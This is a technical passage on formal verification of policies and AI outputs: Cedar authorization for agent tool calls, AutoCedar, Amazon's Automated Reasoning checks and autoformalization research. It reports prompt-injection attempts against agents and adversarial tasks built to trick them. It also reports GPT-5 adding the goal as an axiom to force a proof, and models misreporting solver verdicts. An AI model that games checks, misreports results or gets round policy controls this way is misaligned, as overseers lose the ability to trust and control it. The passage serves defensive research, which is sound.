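Cedar's symbolic compiler translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that extends SAT solving to numbers, strings and sets. To compare two policy sets, it builds a formula that is satisfiable exactly when one set allows a request the other denies. If the solver finds a solution, the tool turns it into a concrete request. If none exists, the two sets allow the same requests for all data that conform to the schema.

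Suppose a developer wonders whether Policy 1 also needs the condition `context.amount > 0`. Let *a* be the amount, *t* the order's total and *d* the statement that the order is disputed. Policies 1 and 2 together allow the support agent's refund when

*a* ≤ 100 ∧ *a* ≤ *t* ∧ ¬*d*.

The new version adds 0 < *a*. The solver searches for values that make one formula true and the other false, and might return *a* = −5, *t* = 40 and *d* false. So the original policies allow a refund of −$5, which a badly designed payment system might treat as a charge. Smith's factoring program had the same kind of gap when it returned −1 and −14.

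Now suppose the developer deletes Policy 2 and adds `unless { resource.disputed }` to Policy 1. If the schema requires the attribute, the solver finds no difference, because both versions yield the formula above. But they treat order 1003 differently. In the new version, its missing attribute causes an error in the permit policy, so Cedar denies the refund. The equivalence result still holds, but the proof covers only models whose data conform to the schema. The real database does not conform, so the second of the five conditions fails.

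Two theorems justify relying on the compiler. According to Cedar's documentation, its encoding is sound, meaning that the formula represents every result the policies can produce on well-formed input. This rules out missed differences. The encoding is also complete, meaning that every result the formula represents occurs for some well-formed input, which rules out false alarms.

Groups made completeness hard to achieve. In Cedar, two teams can't each be a member of the other, but a solver might generate data in which they are. Forbidding such cycles for all entities requires quantifiers, which make the problem undecidable. Cutler and colleagues therefore forbid them only among the finitely many entities that the policies' expressions refer to, and show that this is enough.

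In 2024, both theorems had been proved only on paper. Torlak has since proved them in Lean and verified the component that turns a solver's solution into an example request. The solver has no such proof, so users have to trust it. Torlak also verified five analyses that AWS uses in a service. A demonstration tool built on these analyses found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications, and each query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve. Developers can analyse their policies with the open-source toolkit that AWS announced in *Introducing Cedar Analysis*.

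### Testing the program that runs

Applications run a separate program of nearly 16,000 lines, written in Rust, which nobody has proved correct. Its developers generate millions of random policies, requests and data sets and give them to both the Rust program and the Lean version. If the answers differ, at least one has a fault. The parser has no Lean version, so the developers test it directly, for example by checking that a policy stays the same when the program prints it and reads it back.

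Isabelle generated the code for the plan validator check_plan from verified definitions. Disselkoen and colleagues considered a similar approach but decided that code generated from Lean would be too hard to debug and maintain. They also found the tools for proving Rust programs correct too limited.

| Method | Faults found |
|---|---|
| Proofs about the validator in Lean | 4 |
| Comparing the Rust and Lean authorizers | 6 |
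| Comparing the Rust and Lean validators | 4 |
| Testing the parser and formatter | 8 |
| Testing whether accepted policies cause type errors | 3 |

The proofs revealed 4 faults, and the tests revealed 21. One of the faults revealed by the proofs made the validator run forever on certain inputs that random tests were extremely unlikely to generate. The comparisons also exposed mistakes in the Lean version, which rejected some valid internet addresses.

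Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine faults that the tests missed and the developers have since fixed. The most worrying was in the Rust code for `in`, the operator that determines whether an entity belongs to a group. Such a fault can give a user the rights of a group they don't belong to, even though every theorem about the Lean version remains true. According to Lean's website, AWS releases a new version of Cedar only if the Lean version, the proofs and the comparison tests are up to date. This is strong evidence, though not proof, that the program meets the fourth condition and derives only by the rules.

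### Checking an agent's tool calls

To control an agent with Cedar, developers put a program called a harness between the language model and its tools. When the model generates a call to refund $60 on order 1001, the harness builds a request with the agent as principal, the tool as action, the order as resource and the amount in the context. It runs the tool only if Cedar allows the request.

The main advantage, as Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) point out in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, is that the policies are outside the text the model reads. An attacker who hides instructions in a customer's email may get the model to attempt a forbidden refund, but those instructions cannot make the policy engine allow it.

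Amazon chose Cedar for the policy feature of Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. According to *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), this feature translates rules from ordinary language into Cedar and checks the result with the validator and symbolic analysis. These checks look for general faults, such as conflicts between policies, but do not compare the result with a reviewed formal statement of each requirement, so they would not detect a limit of $1,000 where the user had asked for $100.

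### Policies for a medical-records agent

Mondl and colleagues built a similar translator. A program derives a schema from the agent's tool descriptions, and Gemini 3 Pro writes policies from the agent's instructions and a policy document. Cedar's own tools then look for syntax errors, conflicts and policies that can never apply, while Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether the policies match the document. Gemini 3 Pro then revises the policies in response to any criticism.

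They tested the policies on recorded runs from MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with electronic medical records. Other researchers had written 88 safety rules for the benchmark and implemented 23 of them by hand. For a fair comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 also transcribed restrictions from that implementation's code into Cedar. The table shows how many runs contained a call that the Cedar policies would have blocked.

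| Tasks | Agent's tools | All runs | Runs that tried to change a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | basic web requests | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
| Ordinary | specialized tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary | specialized tools with the handwritten rules | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | basic web requests | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial | specialized tools | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
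| Adversarial | specialized tools with the handwritten rules | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

The adversarial tasks were designed to trick the agent into breaking the rules. The agent tried to change a record in 99 runs of these tasks, and the policies blocked all 99. However, they also blocked 253 of the 259 runs of ordinary tasks in which it tried to change a record. A single policy that forbade all changes would have scored 100% in every row of the last column.

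Two of the most active rules required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before changing a record. An agent in a recording can't respond to a refusal by asking for confirmation, but a live agent could, so it might complete more of its tasks. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the safety policy they could enforce. They did not measure whether agents remained useful, though they warn that developers may switch off policies that are too strict.

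The structure of the policies is also risky. The first one permits everything, and all the others are forbids, so a call goes through unless a forbid applies. Many of the forbids apply only if `context has session` is true. The `session` attribute, which the schema makes optional, contains facts about the conversation so far, such as whether the user has confirmed a change. If the harness doesn't supply it, these forbids do not apply, and neither the agent nor the user has to confirm anything. Mondl and colleagues describe their enforcement as "fail-closed", because the harness blocks the agent's actions if it or the engine encounters an error. But testing for a missing attribute with `has` doesn't raise an error. Permits with explicit conditions would be safer, since the agent has a fixed list of tools.

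### Fixing the target before writing the policy

AutoCedar, the system that Vatsa and colleagues built, first constructs a formal target and then has a language model write a policy that meets it. The target has two parts for each kind of request, such as refunds by agents on orders. The *floor* is a set of requests that the policy must allow, and the *ceiling* is a set outside which it must deny everything. If *P* is the set of requests that the policy allows, the target requires

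floor ⊆ *P* ⊆ ceiling.

A language model translates each sentence of the requirements into a small condition, which a reviewer (a person or another language model) approves or rejects. A program combines the approved conditions into floors and ceilings. If the requirements allow the agent to refund up to $100 and forbid all other refunds, the floor and the ceiling are identical. If they leave other refunds unspecified, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer for an answer.

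The model then writes a policy, and Cedar's symbolic compiler checks it against the target, which the model cannot change. If the policy allows too much or too little, the model receives a message to tighten or loosen it, with an example request if there is one.

In one experiment, GPT-6-Luna wrote policies for 200 cases with known correct answers. With AutoCedar, 178 policies allowed exactly the right requests, compared with 132 when the same model wrote them directly. AutoCedar produced no policy in 3 cases. The other 19 policies met their targets, but the targets were wrong. In 17 of these, the floor (the set of requests a policy must allow) included requests that the correct policy denies, so a policy had to grant improper access for the solver to certify it.

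Another experiment used 316 access requests based on requirements for course-registration, conference-reviewing and medical-records systems. This time the model also had to write the schemas.

| | Requests the schema could express | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoCedar | 270 | 268 |
| Direct generation | 253 | 109 |

Vatsa and colleagues point out that combining the floors AutoCedar calculates already produces a policy that meets the target. The improvement over direct generation therefore probably comes from translating and reviewing the requirements one sentence at a time, not from the final search for a policy. The reviewer is therefore crucial, but the study did not test AutoCedar with human reviewers. The 200 test cases were also easier than real documents, because a language model had written their requirements from precise specifications.

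The target also omits any action that the requirements neither allow nor restrict. If the requirements never mention deleting customer accounts and the model adds a policy that lets the agent delete them, no check against the target will reject that policy.

### What an allowed call can still do

Some attributes in a request are true by construction. The harness can pass the same amount to Cedar and to the payment system, so the refund that Cedar checks is the refund that the customer receives. Others are claims that may be false. One of the medical policies blocks any call whose stated purpose isn't "patient care", but the agent fills in the purpose, so an agent that misuses a record can pass this check by writing those words. Likewise, code outside Cedar has to work out from the conversation whether the user confirmed a change. If that code gets it wrong, the third condition fails, and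 Cedar applies its rules correctly to false information.

Cedar also doesn't check the agent's reasons for a request. If a customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived and the model requests a $60 refund on order 1001 as a result, the request still satisfies Policy 1. The policy limits each refund request to the order's total, but it doesn't prevent refunds based on false claims.

A rule that compares each refund with the order's total does not cap the loss over several requests. If the agent refunds $60 twice on order 1001, which totals $80, Cedar allows both refunds and the customer gets back $120. Cedar does not retain earlier requests, which Mondl and colleagues name as a limitation for agents that work in many steps. The company could store the amount already refunded as an attribute of the order and include it in the comparison. The harness would then have to update the attribute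 before checking the next request, since two simultaneous requests could otherwise both read the old amount.

Tool calls that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination. An agent allowed to read customer records and send emails can email the records to a stranger, even though a sensible rule permits each call. A shield could prevent this because it checks where a sequence of actions may lead. A Cedar policy can prevent it only if the harness tracks what the agent has read and adds this to the context of every later request.

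## Language models that translate text into logic

A policy engine or a plan checker can apply its rules correctly even if a language model has mistranslated the user's wishes into those rules. To get the right result, the user also needs a *faithful formalization*, a formula that means what the original sentence meant in its context. No solver can prove that a formula is faithful, because the original sentence is in English, not logic.

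Amazon's Bedrock platform sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which relies on such translations to test whether a chatbot's answers follow from a company's written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how the service works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* and report "soundness" above 99%.

### From a policy to a verdict

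Their example is a park with these admission rules:

- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but any discount incurs a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits, which are worth $1 each and cost $3 for five. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off.
- A 10% tax applies to whatever the visitor spends.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season. The chatbot answers that she doesn't have enough money.

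Before any questions arrive, the service splits the policy into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. The low-season rule becomes

*lowSeason* → *admissionFee* = 0.75 × *baseFee*.

The service then merges variables with similar descriptions, so that two passages about the same fee do not get separate variables. An and colleagues call the result a policy model, but "rule set" is a clearer name because the result is a set of formulas, not a model in the logician's sense. The service produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from one 274-page document.

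When the chatbot answers, the service uses a language model to translate the question and answer three times, each time into a premise P and a conclusion C. In this example, P is that the visitor is a senior, it is the low season and she has $35.40, and C is that she may not enter. A solver compares the translations. A translation supports the pair of P and C if it implies P → C and does not imply ¬P. By default, the service continues only if all three translations support the pair.

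The solver then tests the pair against the rule set Γ and returns the first verdict in this table whose condition holds.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Impossible | Γ implies ¬P |
| Invalid | Γ and P together imply ¬C |
| Valid | Γ and P together imply C |
| Satisfiable | Γ and P together imply neither C nor ¬C |

The order matters because if P contradicts the rules, every conclusion follows from Γ and P. The first row prevents the service from reporting this vacuous result as Valid.

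The verdict on the park answer is Satisfiable, and the solver returns one scenario in which the senior can't afford to enter and one in which she can. Without credits, her fee is 60% of $37.50 plus $10, which is $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, and she is 35 cents short. If she uses 15 credits, her fee rises to 75% of $37.50 plus $10, or about $38.13. But she pays $15 of that with credits that cost her $9, so she spends about $32.13, or $35.34 with tax, and can enter. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct.

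Even the solver's verdict is too lenient. The right verdict is Invalid, because the chatbot answered that the visitor cannot get in and the second scenario shows that she can. The error came from the translation, which left open whether she buys credits, although "can" in the question means that there is some way to get in. It did no harm, because the service approves only answers with the verdict Valid.

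### What the 99% figure measures

An and colleagues define soundness as

1 − (claims wrongly approved ÷ all claims tested).

This soundness figure is a statistic from a test. The test used questions and human-annotated answers about 59 documents from the ConditionalQA dataset. Wrong answers were made by removing conditions, reversing claims or merging contradictory conditions. This gave 563 cases, 377 of them valid, and each case was run three times. Nobody had corrected the rule sets by hand.

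Of the 1,689 decisions, 10 were wrong approvals, so measured soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. The service approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid claims, or 15%. The table compares the service with LINC, another system that combines a language model with a prover, and with language models that judge the answer directly.

| System | Valid claims approved (of 1,131) | Other claims approved (of 558) | Measured soundness | Wrong approvals as a share of all approvals |
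|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| Amazon, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 6.8% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| Language-model judge, three calls agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| Language-model judge, one call with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% |

A soundness theorem holds for every document, whereas measured soundness describes a sample and changes with its mix of valid and invalid claims. A program that approved everything would score 67% on this test, but it would score 99% if it were checking a chatbot that is right 99% of the time. A program that approved nothing would always score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, and they also report the share of valid claims approved.

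They chose the measure because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know what share of all requests end in a wrong approval. Someone who has just received an approved answer needs to know what share of approvals are wrong, which the last column shows. In this test, it was about one in 18. The rate would be lower for a chatbot that makes fewer mistakes. If 10% of its answers were wrong and the service's error rates stayed the same, about 1.3% of approvals would be wrong. But An and colleagues point out that the mechanically altered answers in the test may not fully represent the mistakes language models make in practice. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because each case counts three times and the ten wrong approvals may come from as few as four cases.

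### A correct proof of a false claim

The solver inside the service is sound in the sense that a theorem describes, so most wrong approvals presumably start with a translation error. Suppose an airline's policy includes the sentence "No refund is due unless the passenger applied within 30 days." Let *d* stand for "a refund is due" and *a* for "the passenger applied within 30 days". A faithful formula is ¬*a* → ¬*d*, or equivalently *d* → *a*. Applying in time is necessary for a refund, but the sentence does not make it sufficient.

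Suppose the language model translates "unless" as "if and only if", giving *d* ↔ *a*. A passenger takes her flight, which leaves on time, and applies for a refund the next day. The chatbot tells her, "You applied within 30 days, so you are entitled to a refund." This answer translates to the premise *a* and the conclusion *d*, which the solver can prove.

1. *d* ↔ *a* (rule set)
2. *a* → *d* (from line 1)
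3. *a* (premise)
4. *d* (modus ponens, from lines 2 and 3)

The verdict is Valid, every step of the proof is correct, and the airline owes her nothing. With the faithful formula, the verdict would have been Satisfiable, because *d* → *a* allows *a* to be true while *d* is false. The third of the five conditions fails because line 1 is false in the intended model.

Translating the answer three times cannot prevent this. All three translations will probably be *a* and *d*, which is correct. The mistake is in the rule set, which the service creates once and uses for every answer.

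Contradictions between rules are easier to catch. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, the document first said that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but a later section made an exception for passengers denied boarding. The language model turned the first statement into a rule without exceptions. When a chatbot correctly told a passenger who had been denied boarding that they were eligible, the service returned Impossible and displayed the two conflicting rules, so a reviewer could correct the first one. The formula *d* ↔ *a* may not conflict with any other rule, so a reviewer may have to find it by reading the rules.

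### Translating there and back

One way to look for unfaithful formulas is to translate each formula back into English. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applies this idea to 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. A language model translated each rule into a formula, the formula back into English, and the new English into a second formula. A solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. If not, a language model identified the step that went wrong, and the program redid that step and the ones after it, up to three times.

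| Translator | Model that located errors | Traffic rules: before repair | Traffic rules: after repair | Wildlife rules: before repair | Wildlife rules: after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 85% | 62% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 61% | 83% | 67% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 91% | 67% | 95% |

The percentages are the shares of rules whose two formulas were equivalent. GPT-5.2 did worse at locating errors than at translating. It attributed the error to the first translation in 83% of attempts on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules, mostly because the prompt included an instruction to examine that step first.

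Equivalence is weak evidence of faithfulness, however. The formula *d* ↔ *a* becomes "A refund is due if and only if the passenger applied within 30 days", which any competent translator turns back into *d* ↔ *a*. The two formulas are equivalent, so the rule passes. If the second and third translations are perfect, every rule passes, no matter how bad the first translation was. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses errors that appear in both formulas, such as a condition that the first translation drops.

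The check can still be useful if sentences that are hard to translate once are also hard to translate again. To test this, Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate, smaller language model to compare each original rule with its English back-translation. Across all their experiments with repair, this model classified the two texts as contradictory or unrelated for 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. Passing is therefore some evidence of a faithful translation, but the smaller model is unreliable on legal text, so neither percentage is a true error rate.

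Exceptions were one of four recurring problems among the 26 rules that no repair method could fix in at least one experiment. The back-translation turned the exception into a positive statement, and the next translation inverted its meaning, which can happen with "unless". The check did flag those cases. For a stable misreading like *d* ↔ *a*, the English back-translation is the useful part of the procedure, because a person who knows the airline's policy will see at once that it is wrong.

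### Whether models change the premises to get a proof

A language model may mistranslate a text by accident, but one that writes both the premises and the proof could also choose premises that make the proof easier. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025, using 303 logic problems in English. The models had to write the premises as axioms in the proof assistant Lean, state the conclusion as a theorem, and prove or refute it. They could also answer that the conclusion was uncertain or that they had failed. Lean checks the proof but accepts any axioms it is given.

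Kim and colleagues count an unfaithful translation as gaming if it allows a proof that a faithful one would not, whether or not the model intended this. In some runs, they told the models which answer to prove, and ran each problem once for "true" and once for "false". In others, they added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. When the models wrote everything in one pass, they showed no sign of systematic gaming and usually reported failure when told to prove the wrong answer. Each model proved both answers for 7 to 11 of the 203 problems from one of the two datasets, and most of these problems had contradictory premises or wrong labels.

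The hint may have had some effect. Among wrong answers, a language model grader judged the formalization unfaithful in 17 of 49 cases with the hint and 12 of 75 without it. These numbers are small, and the grader made mistakes, such as missing a case in which DeepSeek-R1 had translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

Dividing the work into two stages produced more unfaithful results. The models first wrote the axioms and the theorem. They were then supposed to write the proof without changing either, but GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, it assumed the conclusion. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises in the first stage.

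Both patterns appear in one problem, where a premise stated that someone had won at a certain place and the conclusion was about winning at the event held there. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, could not complete the proof and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it then reported the answer as uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event. Its reasoning trace included a remark that this reading would make the theorem trivial.

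A program can catch the added axioms by comparing the two files, and should reject any proof whose axioms have changed. Catching the mistranslated premise is much harder, because both files contain the same wrong formula. A sensible precaution is to hide the conclusion from the model that translates the premises. Amazon's service does this in effect, since it translates the policy before anyone asks a question.

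### Conclusions that need an unstated assumption

Faithfulness is harder to define when a text relies on things everyone takes for granted. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues studied this in *Know Your Limits* (2026), using real non-disclosure agreements from the ContractNLI dataset. Each example pairs a passage from a contract with a statement that the passage may entail, contradict or leave open. They relabelled examples by a strict logical standard, under which a passage entails a statement only if the statement cannot be false when the passage is true. This changed 71 labels from "entailed" to "open" and 14 from "open" to "entailed".

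For example, one contract allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. A lawyer might well infer that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but this assumes that the agreement states the purpose. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether a passage was enough to support a statement.

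Wang and colleagues then compared three methods for judging entailment. In the first, a language model judged the English text directly. In the second, it translated the text into formulas and judged those. In the third, it translated the text and the solver Z3 judged the formulas. The error columns show the share of all examples in which a method reported an entailment that the strict labels did not support.

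| Model | Accuracy: model judges formulas | Accuracy: solver | Unsupported entailments: model judges English | Unsupported entailments: solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0% | 74.5% | 20.3% | 3.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.3% | 60.3% | 17.4% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.2% | 45.3% | 12.1% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.1% | 48.3% | 25.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% | 42.1% | 30.4% | 11.3% |

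For all five models, the solver reported fewer unsupported entailments than the model did when reading English, but it was less accurate than the model was when judging formulas. This is partly because the solver could not reach a conclusion when the translation omitted a fact it needed. With DeepSeek-V3.2's formulas, it labelled the statement "open" in 21.5% of all examples even though the passage entailed it. With Claude's formulas, only about half of the solver's errors were wrong labels, and the rest were presumably cases where faulty code gave no usable result.

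When a solver does not reach a conclusion, a lawyer can learn that the contract alone does not settle the matter, and can follow up by checking whether the agreement states the purpose or by adding that as an explicit premise. A language model that adds this assumption without stating it will often reach the answer a lawyer would give, but nobody gets the chance to dispute the assumption.

A language model can misreport a solver's correct verdict. When Wang and colleagues prompted five models to obtain a classification by running the solver, all five sometimes reported one that the solver did not give. Huang and Deng (2026) point out in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* that a solver's certificate covers its verdict but not the sentence in which a language model reports it. A model can also quote the verdict correctly and then draw the opposite conclusion, so checking the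 quotation is not enough. For yes-or-no questions, ordinary software should compute the answer from the verdict and print it, leaving the language model at most to add an explanation.

### Formulas that err on the safe side

An exact translation is often unnecessary. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) distinguishes two uses of a formula. If a program *enforces* the formula, as an access-control engine does, the formula must be *sufficient*, meaning that whatever satisfies it also satisfies the original requirement. If a program *relies* on the formula as a premise, the formula must be *necessary*, meaning that the original statement implies it. A sufficient formula may be too strict and a necessary one too weak, but neither error allows a violation.

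Amazon's checks need both necessary and sufficient translations. The rule set serves as a premise, so each rule should be necessary, meaning that the policy implies it. The policy implies the faithful formula *d* → *a* but not *d* ↔ *a*. The translation of the chatbot's answer, P → C, should be sufficient, meaning that it implies what the chatbot claimed. If the rule set implies P → C, the claim follows from the policy even if neither translation is exact.

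A language model proposes several candidates for such formulas, and a solver orders them by strength. Suppose that *u* is stronger than *v*, meaning that *u* implies *v*. The search for a necessary formula starts with the weakest candidates and moves from *v* to *u* only if the statement also implies *v* → *u*. This works because *v* and *v* → *u* together are equivalent to *u*. The search for a sufficient formula starts with the strongest candidates and moves from *u* to *v* only if *v* ∧ ¬*u* is also sufficient. This works because *v* is equivalent to *u* ∨ (*v* ∧ ¬*u*).

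A language model answers the question at each step. For the refund sentence, *u* is *d* ↔ *a* and *v* is *d* → *a*, and *v* → *u* simplifies to *a* → *d*. The question is therefore whether the policy guarantees a refund to everyone who applies within 30 days. A model that mistranslates "unless" in the whole sentence might still answer this narrower question correctly.

Acar and Goldweber prove two main results about the search and have checked the proofs in Lean. If every step that the language model accepts is correct, the selected formulas are sufficient or necessary, as required, no matter how poor the candidates are. If the model also accepts every correct step, the search finds the weakest sufficient candidates and the strongest necessary ones. Wrongly rejecting a step can therefore only make the result less precise. The first theorem still relies on the language model to accept only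 correct steps, and a wrong acceptance can make the result unsafe.

Their example from cloud computing is a requirement that all methods of a web interface have logging enabled. Four of the ten candidate formulas required logging on all methods if there are any, and three also required that at least one method exist. Choosing the most common version would mean accepting an interface with no methods, which satisfies the requirement only vacuously. The search started from the stronger version, and the language model did not accept the step to the weaker one. The stronger version was the intended one, because Amazon's cloud treats an interface without logging as a violation. The two formulas differ only when there are no methods, so an engineer who is unsure what the requirement means knows to ask whether an interface with no methods should pass.

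Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 64 requirements for cloud resources. In 44 of them, all candidates were equivalent. An expert assessed the selections for the other 20 after deploying compliant and non-compliant configurations to see what each requirement permits.

| Method of selection | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | No formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common candidate | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
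| Language model picks the most consistent candidate | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Search by strength | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model judges each candidate separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

With no unsafe results in 20 cases, the failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Acar and Goldweber also used a solver to check 30 steps that the language model had accepted. The solver confirmed 22, refuted 1 and could not decide 7. The refuted step did not affect a final selection, but it shows that the first theorem's assumption can fail in practice.

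A larger study of 152 statements found at least three unsafe selections. It also revealed that the program assumes the strongest candidates are sufficient, whereas the search described in the theorem checks this first. In ten of the 152 cases, no candidate was sufficient. Acar and Goldweber found these cases by hand and counted them as abstentions, which gives a safety rate of at most 98%. The program itself had not abstained, so at most 91% is the fairer figure for someone who uses it as it stands. Adding the missing check would make the program match the theorem.

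### A language model as the interpretation

Every method described so far uses a language model to write formulas. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2026) instead uses one as the *interpretation function*, which assigns truth values to simple statements such as "Valium is addictive". The truth values of longer formulas then follow from the usual rules of the logic.

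Language models contradict themselves, and in classical logic a single contradiction implies everything. The method therefore checks separately whether the model can verify each simple statement and whether it can refute it. A statement counts as true if the model can verify but not refute it, and as false if the model can refute but not verify it. If the model can do both, the evidence conflicts, and if it can do neither, there is no evidence. The reasoner uses a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction about Valium has no consequences for ibuprofen.

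Allen and colleagues prove that the logic's rules remain sound and complete when a language model serves as the interpretation function. The program stores the language model's first answer about each statement and reuses it. The stored answers therefore form one of the ordinary models of the logic, and sound rules preserve truth in every such model. Conversely, any ordinary model could arise as a table of stored answers, so the rules also remain complete.

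The same proof would work if the program got its answers from coin tosses instead of a language model. It guarantees only that the program reasons correctly from the stored answers, whose truth depends entirely on the language model. Even if the second of the five conditions holds, and the intended model lies inside the class covered by the proof, the table of answers can still be a different member of that class. Allen and colleagues state that their theorems do not concern the quality of the answers. They also assume that each formula keeps its meaning when it is worded for the language model.

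They tested the quality separately with six older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions from two factual benchmarks. The three larger models both verified and refuted about 30% of the proposed answers, and could do neither for about 11%. On the remaining answers, their average macro F1 (a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) was 0.70 on one benchmark and 0.74 on the other. When they had to choose between true and false for every answer, they scored 0.63 and 0.66. The higher scores on the remaining answers are probably due in part to leaving out the harder questions.

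Allen and colleagues tested the method on 228 statements they wrote about medicines, some deliberately false, such as a rule that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The reasoner derived 712 further statements, including that Valium, a benzodiazepine, is not addictive. GPT-4o refuted this one, and the program reported 92 such conflicts in total. A consistency check would not have found these errors, because false rules can be consistent with one another.

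Each conflict means only that the rules and the language model disagree. In this test the rules were wrong by design, but in a real database a pharmacist would have to decide which was right. If the rules and the language model shared an error, there would be no conflict. The whole set of statements remained satisfiable, but that is not very reassuring, because this logic allows a statement to be both verified and refuted.

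### The case for keeping the solver

A company could skip the formulas and ask a capable language model whether each answer follows from its policy. In Amazon's test, the judge with extended thinking approved nearly four times as many valid claims as the service did, and its approvals were only slightly less reliable. Language models have also improved since then. Arguments for the solver that depend on their current reasoning mistakes, such as the wrong answer about the park, may not hold for long.

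A better argument for using a solver is that it keeps many separate judgments consistent. Acar and Goldweber also asked the same language model about each candidate separately, without the solver's ordering by strength (last row of the table on cloud requirements). The model approved five unsafe formulas and rejected all the candidates in six cases. In three cases it accepted a formula but rejected a stronger one that implied it, so at least one of the two judgments was wrong. With the solver's ordering, the model made no unsafe selections.

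A solver is also less likely than a language-model judge to approve a wrong answer after repeated revisions. Amazon's service gives reasons for its verdicts, which a chatbot can use to revise rejected answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. But each revision also gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. An and colleagues tested this with 14 questions that could not be answered from the source documents, allowing up to ten revisions each. Amazon's service approved an answer to 1 question, a judge that required three language-model calls to agree approved answers to 9, and a single language-model judge approved answers to all 14. The sample is tiny, but it is realistic for a chatbot to keep rewriting an answer until a judge accepts it.

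People can also check a solver's result without trusting the language model. Anyone who doubts the verdict about the park can redo the arithmetic for 15 credits, and an independent prover can confirm a verdict of Valid from the rules the service lists. If a bad translation made the verdict wrong, the mistake is in a particular formula. A reviewer who finds *d* ↔ *a* can replace it with *d* → *a*, and the correction applies to every later answer. A company that relies on a language model's judgment can change the prompt, but it has no comparable way to know that the misreading is gone.

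This advantage depends on someone reviewing the rules. In the Ryanair case study, reviewers spent several hours correcting the rule set. On 62 test claims, wrong approvals fell from 2 to 0 out of 18, and the share of valid claims approved rose from 25% to only 45%. Only about a third of the test claims were new to the reviewers, so these figures probably overstate the improvement.

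## Verifying the proof checker itself

Isabelle checked the derivations in the embedded deontic logics, and Lean checked the theorems about Cedar. In both proof assistants, a small part of the program, the *kernel*, makes the final check on every proof. Other parts may search for a proof by any method, even with a language model, because the kernel rejects their mistakes. The kernel belongs to the *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly, without a proof of its own, for a verification result to hold. A kernel that accepts a proof of a falsehood such as 0 = 1 can accept a proof of anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

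A kernel's logic may be unsound, which violates the first of the five conditions, or its code may not follow the rules of that logic, which violates the fourth. Logicians have tried to rule out unsoundness by formalizing a proof assistant's logic inside a proof assistant.

### A copy of higher-order logic inside Isabelle

In *HOL in HOL*, Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026) investigated what Isabelle/HOL can prove about a copy of its own logic. The copy is a deep embedding, so Isabelle handles the copy's formulas as data. The copy has a type of individuals, a type of truth values, and a type of functions between any two types. Fifteen rules determine what counts as a derivation.

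A proof in Isabelle shows that the copy is consistent, meaning that its rules never derive falsehood, as long as the copy has no axiom of infinity. The proof first shows that the rules are sound and then constructs a model. Falsehood is false in that model, so the rules cannot derive it.

The model needs only one individual. A property of individuals is a function from individuals to truth values, so there are two such properties. There are 2² = 4 functions from truth values to truth values, and 2⁴ = 16 properties of those functions. These numbers grow quickly for more complicated types, but every type is finite, so a computer could in principle find the truth value of any formula in the model by checking every case.

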